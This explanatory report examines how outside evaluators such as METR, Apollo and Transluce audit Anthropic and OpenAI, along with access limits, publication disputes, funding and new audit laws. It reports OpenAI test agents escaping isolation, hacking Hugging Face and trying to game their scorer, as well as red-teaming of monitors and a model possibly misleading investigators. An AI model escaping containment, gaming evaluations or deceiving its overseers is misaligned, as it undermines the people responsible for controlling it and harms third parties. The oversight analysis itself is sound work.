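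If Anthropic is allowed but not required to redact customer data, six outsiders could read what people typed to Claude. That could include messages from employees of businesses whose contracts might not allow outsiders to read them.

"Customer data" includes names and conversations, but it may not include account-level records of flags and suspensions. If Anthropic regards those as its own safety records, METR can check a good deal without reading any conversations.

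In a separate pilot, Anthropic gave outside researchers partial access to study how people use Claude. It kept all the raw data and computation on its own servers, and no outsider saw raw conversations. METR appears to have been one of the partners. Anthropic could review the partners' work only to protect user privacy and its own confidential information, to keep out material that would help people break its usage policies, and to check accuracy. The partners were otherwise free to publish inconvenient findings. The accuracy clause deserves the most scrutiny, because a company can sincerely believe that an inconvenient finding is inaccurate.

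### The four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". The agreements the company announced on November 16 are narrower. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | Length and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
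| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests missed | Samples of the model at different stages, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records for that run | Terms for a second assessment, of the monitoring systems, still under discussion |
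| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough and cover enough | Selected models, the tests and their results, data on model behaviour, and safety documents | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which it studies with its own software | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some for the public |

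In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses and software rewards the good ones. The transcripts METR will sample therefore record a model working on training tasks, not customers asking for help.

None of these lists mentions customers' conversations. The closest item is Apollo's plan to test the claim that models have not tried to subvert OpenAI's controls "during internal use", meaning use by the company itself. Assessors could still come across some users' text by accident. Training data may include conversations that users allowed OpenAI to train on, and the phrase "model behavior data" in Transluce's terms is vague enough to cover users' conversations too.

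Leaving out customer data makes sense for the questions the assessors are studying. Apollo, for example, can study whether training rewarded a model for deceiving its developers without knowing what anyone asked ChatGPT. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the main purpose of an audit in the strict sense.

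The assessments also have limits on time and people. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. If the agreed period ended in June, a serious incident in July would fall outside it. OpenAI did agree not to withhold information merely because it was unfavourable.

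Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them but whom the company hasn't approved for interviews, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Apollo can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

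METR has more freedom, but only within the one training run, where it sets its own priorities. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. According to Mother Jones, which quotes the proposal, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. Because METR works under very different terms at the two companies, "METR found no serious problem" would mean much less at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

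### What the evaluators have published since

METR's list of publications up to November 5 includes two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. The first, on October 20, covers the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from such misalignment from "very low" in February to "low". The second review, on November 5, covers the risks of automating AI research.

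Both reviews respond to sections that Anthropic wrote. METR's list doesn't connect either review to the six embedded staff, and it includes no separate report from that team. Boise State Public Radio mentions a recent report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development that worried people in the field. This may be the November 5 review, but the station doesn't name it.

In May, before it had employee-level access at Anthropic, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The review is good evidence that METR did not need employee-level access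 to disagree with Anthropic, though that access may help it find more.

The clearest results come from short tests of internal monitoring, the software that checks a developer's own AI agents for misbehaviour. In March METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar three-week test at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also found a number of new vulnerabilities. An auditor could test the monitoring of customers in much the same way, using planted conversations.

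The November agreements will take longer to produce results. Even if work began the day they were announced, Transluce's six weeks would end on December 28 and Apollo's four months in mid-March 2027.

### Which commitments the evaluators can check

The table below applies the seven sample commitments from the start to the reported terms. It assumes that METR is not allowed to open customers' conversations or identity documents at Anthropic. Neither company has published such a list, so the entries are inferences.

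| Commitment | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests safeguards before release | Yes, from test results and release approvals | Partly; Transluce examines the alignment tests and plans to study their role in release decisions in 2027 |
| Staff review flagged misuse on time | Timing only, if METR may see a case log without names | No |
| Banned users stay out | The procedure and code for matching accounts, not the matches | No |
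| Minors get extra protection | The settings, using test accounts; not whether real users' ages are right | No |
| Only verified users get restricted cyber tools | The approval rules, not the identity checks or what users did | No |
| Customer data stays out of training | Data sources and filter logs, without searching for customers' text | No, although Apollo sees some training data |
| Deletion happens on schedule | Dates in the deletion log, if that isn't customer data; not surviving copies | No |

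The middle column may overstate METR's access. The scope of "employee-level" access depends on which employees the company means. METR's access resembles that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, which may have no reason to use the systems that handle age checks, payments or deletion.

A disclosure in the August risk report shows how much an evaluator can learn without reading conversations. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on traffic through the platforms where people rate the models' responses. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

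SecureBio is reviewing the chapter that contains this disclosure. An evaluator could confirm from system records alone when the gap began and ended, which models it affected and how many exchanges passed through. She could also find out why nobody noticed for eleven months. But she couldn't tell whether anyone had obtained dangerous help unless she, or software she trusted, examined the exchanges.

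A small random sample wouldn't be enough. If she read 3,000 exchanges and found nothing harmful, the upper limit on the harmful share would be 0.1%, which would still allow 133,000 harmful exchanges. It would be better to run the missing classifiers over whatever exchanges Anthropic had kept and read a sample of those flagged. The exchanges came from contractors rather than customers, so the company may find it easier to show them to an outsider.

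### Why the companies hold customer data back, and what evaluators miss

The companies' stated reasons for limiting access mostly concern their own interests. Reuters reported that both worried about outside reviewers leaking trade secrets. The grounds on which OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo do not separately include user privacy. Anthropic did list user privacy as a ground for reviewing research in its usage-data pilot.

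There are strong reasons to protect customers, even when a company doesn't state them. Businesses sign contracts that restrict who may see their data. OpenAI complained in the copyright case that its users had no chance to object, and the same complaint would apply to users whose conversations METR read.

An evaluator that holds sensitive records is also another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believed the attackers had obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. This risk is a stronger argument against letting records leave Anthropic than against letting METR staff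 read them on Anthropic's own computers.

Evaluators and other safety researchers have complained more about limited access to staff and internal documents than about missing customer data. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's assessors had very narrow scopes and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews with employees matter because they "help you find your blind spots". METR has also asked for private interviews with staff.

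Access to Slack would also help an auditor check whether the case log is complete. If employees discussed a serious misuse case in March that isn't in the March log, the auditor could discover the omission without searching any customer's account. But employees may paste customers' messages into their discussions, so a strict ban on customer data could be a reason to withhold Slack as well.

The evaluators' priorities may reflect their expertise. METR, Apollo and Goodfire mainly study how AI models behave, and they can do much of that work without customers' records. Someone checking age limits, bans or deletion would probably give those records a much higher priority.

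Staffing is another constraint. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right about the company as a whole, but permission is a bigger obstacle than staffing when the task is to read a random sample of flagged cases. If each case took ten minutes, six people working eight hours a day could read 3,000 in about ten and a half working days.

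### When more queries can replace deeper access

An evaluator who can't get one kind of access may be able to bargain for something else. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how well such exchanges work. They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to act as auditors, and gave the probes different combinations of three resources.

The first resource was access to the audited model. At the lowest level, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the numerical scores behind the answer, then the model's hidden layers, which hold its intermediate calculations. The second was data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts available to the auditor. The third was computing power, measured by the size of the probe. The researchers ran each combination 64 times.

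The test of how differently a model treated two groups of people used 1,650 small classifiers. With moderately large probes, going from four queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap between the groups is 1. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small benefit of deeper access makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the answers already contain the information needed to estimate it.

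In the test where a simulated developer substituted one response for another, Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how often they would rank a randomly chosen fake response above a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes given only the final answers stayed at about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries. On average, access to the numerical scores added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05. With all of that access, the average was only about 0.69.

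The remaining task used the same kind of score to measure how well the probes separated lies from honest replies by four open language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters.

| What the probe had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts almost made up for the missing hidden layer, and with Mistral, one of the four models, more transcripts could replace it completely. Goyal and colleagues call the resources "fungible" in this sense, although their results show that the substitution is often incomplete.

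All of these scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new kinds, and extra transcripts sometimes made the probes worse. An auditor looking for a form of deception nobody has seen before should therefore expect much less benefit from more data or fuller access.

An evaluator with limited access, such as SecureBio, could reasonably ask for more queries to measure how often a model answers dangerous questions. If it suspected the company of faking answers, it would do better to insist on seeing the model's internals.

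These experiments don't measure what an auditor loses without user records. Their "data" are queries that the auditor sends to a model, or transcripts from a lie-detection benchmark. Goyal and colleagues suggest that other researchers could add deployment logs as a resource, but they didn't test any. For some commitments, more of one resource can't make up for the lack of another. For example, an auditor could send Claude a million questions and still not know whether anyone at Anthropic had reviewed last Tuesday's flagged accounts.

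## The Hugging Face investigation and the dispute over auditors' independence

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Roughly 700 agents took part, according to the report of an outside inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

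Nearly all the evidence was logs of agents working on test tasks, so users' privacy explains few of the limits on the inquiry. This makes the inquiry useful for studying what a company restricts for other reasons. Those restrictions became part of a wider dispute that autumn over who controls an auditor's work.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that in late July METR proposed that AI companies log cases of agents misbehaving and that independent researchers should ideally investigate the most serious ones. On July 29 METR and OpenAI agreed on an inquiry, which was planned for two days at the company's offices but took six, over three visits.

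The agreement contained seven questions (METR, 2026): which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. The first six closely followed METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the last.

The agreement left out three other topics from the proposal: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

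OpenAI also chose the period the researchers could investigate, June 26 to July 13. OpenAI has said publicly that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after July 13, but the researchers could not investigate either. They could explain how the agents behaved in the attack, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

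For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, it supplied 1,196 on the third visit, including some they already had. It found these with a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board.

The researchers then tested whether this set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching their transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because even if they had traced every message, the upper limit on the missing share would have been about 3%. Still, an auditor of user records would need this kind of comparison with a second source.

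The researchers could not run the main model involved in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and closed it to its own researchers too. The team also could not search the company's systems directly, but it could request more data. It interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The team relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. OpenAI provided free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000, but that model had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. A model from another developer would have avoided this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to either let a competitor's model read its logs or run an open model on its own machines.

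The report's findings were made public even though they reflected badly on OpenAI and OpenAI controlled the terms. About 1,200 agents that the company had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers.

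### What OpenAI could remove or ask to change

OpenAI paid the researchers no fee. Under their agreement, the researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Both sides tried to agree on wording to mark each redaction. For example, the report notes that OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model, to protect its intellectual property. A statement at the top says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

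The researchers also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Some of those edits may well have made it more accurate. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood acknowledge that they worried a difficult experience would deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. Readers can see marked redactions, but they can't tell if the researchers decided to leave something out of the draft.

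The researchers did protect outsiders with one omission, leaving out some of OpenAI's search terms because the terms named other companies' services that nobody had publicly connected with the incident. This is similar to hiding a customer's name, and the findings lost nothing important.

Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the breach and treat its limits as evidence that auditors' authority remains unresolved. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day and says it worked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding (OpenAI, 2026). Wijk and colleagues did not see that report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their brief.

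Wijk and colleagues themselves called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* disagreed, and criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation under such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted a neutral party with editorial independence and the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes. Both views are defensible, since the inquiry revealed much more than OpenAI's word alone would have, but OpenAI had a say in which questions it answered, as an airline would not in a crash investigation.

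### The dispute over publication

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that in private negotiations, as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

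Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was only following its standard practice of redacting confidential information, not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

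These replies are compatible with much of what the sources said. A company that can define "confidential" broadly can control a report without approving its full text. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but most contractors don't have the job of informing the public about their client.

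In September, evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. METR separately proposed that evaluators have nearly the same access as employees and that any limits on it be disclosed.

The evaluators got part of what they wanted. By October 8 Anthropic's talks with some of them had shifted, according to one of Reuters' sources, and a week later Anthropic gave METR the right to publish without the company's approval. In November OpenAI accepted that it could not ask Apollo Research to remove material merely because it was unfavourable. However, the terms that thezvi quotes let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind its conclusions. Apollo can then explain how the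 removal affects those conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

### The three dismissals

On October 1, during these negotiations, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers. AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes the company as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni.

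Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry. In a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said he received no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

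Balesni gave a similar account, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes a joint letter in which the three said they had coordinated their outside communications with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had notified an executive after accidentally clicking on a sensitive email.

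In an October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi points out that OpenAI didn't say whether it had told the three what this further breach was.

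The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Both accounts may be partly true, because an employee whose job is to help an auditor can honestly think he may share a document while his employer honestly thinks he may not. A written list of what staff may show a named auditor would prevent some of these disputes, and an employee could point to it if the company later objected.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, though for narrower access than METR had proposed.

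The effect on other employees is harder to judge. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI can dismiss employees who talk to METR, though not METR's own staff. If Balesni is right, future auditors will learn less from interviews, even if the company had good grounds for all three dismissals.

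### Five powers over an auditor

"Independent" often means only that the auditor works for a different organisation. In practice, independence depends on who holds at least five separate powers.

| Power | Who held it in the Hugging Face inquiry | How a company could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the auditor | OpenAI, which asked METR and Redwood for the analysis | Choose a friendly firm, or one without the right skills |
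| Paying | OpenAI paid no fee but supplied free computing | Offer more work after a mild report |
| Setting the scope | OpenAI set the dates; the two sides agreed on the questions | Keep the most damaging facts outside the brief |
| Editing | The researchers wrote the report; OpenAI could redact it and comment | Remove evidence or press for softer wording |
| Dismissing | OpenAI controlled access to its offices and invited the researchers back twice | End the work when it becomes uncomfortable |

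OpenAI's influence over the scope probably mattered most. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes that OpenAI asked for the analysis and limited the dates it covered. The agreed scope excluded whole subjects, such as OpenAI's safeguards, while the redactions the researchers described removed some detail. PwC's assessments of Facebook had a similar weakness, because Facebook had written the criteria. A company could similarly limit an audit of user records to consumer accounts when most of the misuse came through business customers.

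A company can also limit the scope by allowing too little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before release and received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced its scope and disclosed the shortfall, so readers know to expect less from the result.

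The threat of dismissal can influence an auditor even if the company never carries it out. METR disclosed that its work with unreleased models and the free computing it receives give it an incentive to keep a "cordial relationship" with AI companies. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A contract could reduce this pressure by guaranteeing access for a fixed period and requiring the company to publish its reasons if it ends the work early.

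None of the five powers covers personal ties. METR shares a research centre with staff of AI companies, and it disclosed that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers. Banning all such ties would exclude many qualified people, so it is more practical to disclose them and keep individuals off particular cases.

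### Who should pay

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the embedded evaluators, who come from Accenture's subsidiary Faculty. Direct payment is quick to arrange and puts the cost on the company that creates the need for the audit. But it also gives the evaluator an incentive to be lenient, which is stronger than usual here because Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. Anthropic acknowledged that the field had no settled funding system and said that money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

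Financial auditing shows why the second relationship matters. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. The fees don't prove that Andersen was lenient with Enron, but US law has since barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Companies still pay for their own audits, but these audits can still be useful if other rules limit the client's influence. Protiviti's report on Facebook was critical even though Facebook paid for it.

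Evaluators funded by philanthropy don't have to charge the companies they audit. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, CNBC reports. Its total contributions in 2024 were $13.6 million. If a deep audit cost $5 million a year per company, in line with the "several million" that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the upper assurance levels, $71 million would cover six companies for a little over two years. But METR has other research to fund and fewer than 50 full-time staff. Donors can have their own interests or move on to another cause, and evaluators funded by donations still depend on the companies for access. The $400,000 of free computing that OpenAI provided over six days equals about 3% of METR's 2024 contributions.

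A pooled levy would collect money from all developers and let a separate body assign the auditors, so no company could punish its auditor by withholding a fee. The best evidence for this idea is an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants polluted less.

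The experiment changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked together, so it doesn't show how much a levy would achieve by itself. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI company's safeguards. If the industry controlled the size of the levy, companies could weaken all the auditors at once by keeping it small.

Insurers could also pay for audits. A company that covers a developer against lawsuits loses money if it overlooks poor safeguards, so it has a reason to hire a strict auditor. It may also be able to refuse a claim if the developer concealed something important, which would give the developer a reason to hand over complete records. But the insurer doesn't have the same reason to look for harms for which nobody can sue. It could also respond to a bad audit by raising its price or excluding the risk, without telling the public.

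A levy with assigned auditors seems the best of the four for routine audits, because it addresses both how auditors are chosen and how they are paid. Until one exists, donations are better than fees from the audited company, as long as evaluators also disclose free computing and other benefits.

### Testing the privacy excuse

Anthropic's agreement with METR allows the company to redact customer data. A company could misuse such a clause to remove an embarrassing finding that happens to involve a customer.

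The public record contains no clear example of this. The labeled redaction in the Hugging Face report concerned intellectual property. After METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions as details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. None was customer data, and he said none affected METR's conclusions or tone.

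This is only weak reassurance, because evaluators have so far worked with very little customer data, so a company has little to redact on that ground. For now, trade secrecy is a more plausible excuse for redactions. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what evaluators need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property.

One way to test a privacy redaction is to ask whether a smaller change would protect the customer equally well. Suppose an auditor writes, "Staff closed 14 alerts about a hospital group in Ohio without opening the conversations." The company could fairly replace "a hospital group in Ohio" with "a business customer", but it would have no privacy reason to remove the number of alerts or the fact that staff hadn't opened the conversations. If it deleted the whole sentence, readers would be right to suspect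 another motive.

The test is harder to apply when few customers fit the description. If only two hospital groups had access to a restricted tool, a finding about "a customer of that tool" might let people in the industry identify one of them. In that case, the auditor could combine the case with others, or leave out the tool and report only how staff handled the alerts.

A company that publishes counts of how customers use its models can hardly object on privacy grounds when an auditor publishes a count of unread alerts for an equally large group.

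A company that wants to hide something will probably find it safer to cite privacy to refuse access than to justify redactions later, so the same test should apply to both.

### A neutral reader for the removed text

The companies have a serious case for some control over what auditors publish. A report might leak trade secrets or describe a weakness in enough detail for someone to exploit it. A right to redact can also make a company more willing to share its files. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face team more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of its agents' reasoning, and it might have shown them far less without a say in what they published.

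Two of the protections under discussion in October would have made auditors' work harder. The first would have had company employees observe the embedded evaluators as they worked, which could discourage staff from speaking frankly. The second would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Extending that ban to whole organisations would leave few qualified candidates in such a small field, and METR could not have worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

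In a Financial Express opinion piece, a start-up investor proposes a compromise. Evaluators would control their technical conclusions, and companies could challenge errors and supply more evidence. If publication might enable harm, an independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to withhold. The public version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and a note of any material disagreement.

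The same procedure could cover privacy and trade secrets. The evaluator would give the reviewer the full draft, and the company would mark each passage it wanted removed and explain why. The reviewer would read the marked passages and choose the smallest change that resolved each valid objection. In the hospital example, she would replace the description of the customer and keep the rest. Judges do something similar when they read disputed documents privately before deciding whether the other side may see them.

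The reviewer would be one more person reading sensitive material, but she would rarely need to know who the customer was. The company could replace names with numbers before she saw the draft, and she could read it on the company's premises. She would also need a deadline, or the company could delay the report until its findings were out of date.

She would have to be independent herself, so the company alone should not be able to choose, pay or dismiss her. A standing panel, funded by a levy and assigned to cases at random, would be better than a lawyer the company hires for each dispute.

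A neutral reviewer would help only with text that an evaluator had written. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the reviewer could have ruled on the missing details of how OpenAI trained the main model, but could not have restored anything about the company's safeguards, because the agreement had kept the researchers from examining them.

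## What the laws require of auditors

METR and OpenAI's assessors see what the two developers have agreed to show them, and either company could agree to show less next time. A law can require audits and give auditors a right to evidence. In 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, and California set rules for AI auditors. The same year, the European Commission brought ChatGPT under a law that already requires yearly audits of very large online services.

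The EU law is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which applies to online platforms and search engines. Article 37 covers audits, and Article 40 covers researchers' access to data. The US bills are SB 315, SB 813 and AB 1405.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | DSA Article 37 | DSA Article 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be audited, and when | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Nobody; auditors must register from 2029 | Designated services with at least 45 million monthly EU users, yearly | The same services must supply data when a regulator approves a research project |
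| Who may audit | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Registered auditors; specialists can also seek a state designation | An independent organisation with relevant expertise, for at most ten years in a row | Researchers vetted by a national regulator |
| What they may see | All materials reasonably necessary | Whatever the company agrees to show | All relevant data and premises | Data necessary for the approved project |
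| Protection of personal data and trade secrets | On-site review and limits on notes, to protect the company's secrets and security; no specific rule on users' data | No specific rule on users' data | Professional secrecy, which must not obstruct the audit | A data protection plan for each project; the company can propose other data to protect its secrets |
| Who receives the report | The company; the state and the public get a redacted copy | The company | The company and regulators; the public gets a version without confidential details | The public, free of charge |

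### Illinois requires an audit of catastrophic risks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires a yearly independent audit of companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but not a yearly independent audit.

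The audit covers only Section 10 of the act, which requires the developer to publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

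Of the seven sample commitments, only safety testing before release is clearly within this scope. Bans, reviews of flagged misuse, and identity checks for cyber tools are within it if the developer's framework lists them as safeguards against catastrophe. Age checks, deletion, and the use of customer data in training would normally fall outside it.

The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every serious incident to the state, because the reporting duty is in Section 15. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger California's reporting rule, which covers only a narrow class of incidents. Illinois defines reportable incidents in much the same way.

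The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for her work. The developer can make her read them on its premises and can restrict her from taking notes, copying documents or keeping them. The act justifies these restrictions as protecting trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security and public safety, but doesn't mention users' privacy.

That omission could help either side in a dispute. An auditor could argue that flagged conversations are reasonably necessary and that the legislature gave the developer no privacy exception. The developer could answer that Section 30 preserves its duties under other laws, including privacy laws. Reading the conversations on the premises would be a sensible compromise, since it protects customers as well as trade secrets.

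The developer chooses and pays the auditor. No state official has to approve the choice, whereas the FTC had to approve Facebook's. The fee can't depend on the audit's result. The report must give an opinion on whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain the auditor's methods, the kinds of information she reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it. The act doesn't clearly entitle officials to an unredacted report, though legislators seem to have expected them to obtain some, because a separate clause exempts unredacted reports held by officials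 from freedom-of-information requests.

Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million would be about 0.2% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity may be a stronger incentive than the fine.

### California regulates auditors but requires no audits

California's governor signed two laws on September 9, 2026. The first (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria and decide how it would suspend or remove a designation. It must consider poor cybersecurity as one of the grounds for doing so, which is relevant to any auditor who holds users' records.

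The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary, and nothing in the text requires developers to hire a designated organisation or undergo an audit. The law does give them a small incentive to volunteer. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit done to the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. An unfavourable audit could presumably help the plaintiff.

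Designated organisations must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their own methods, governance and funding. They don't have to report what they found at the companies they audited.

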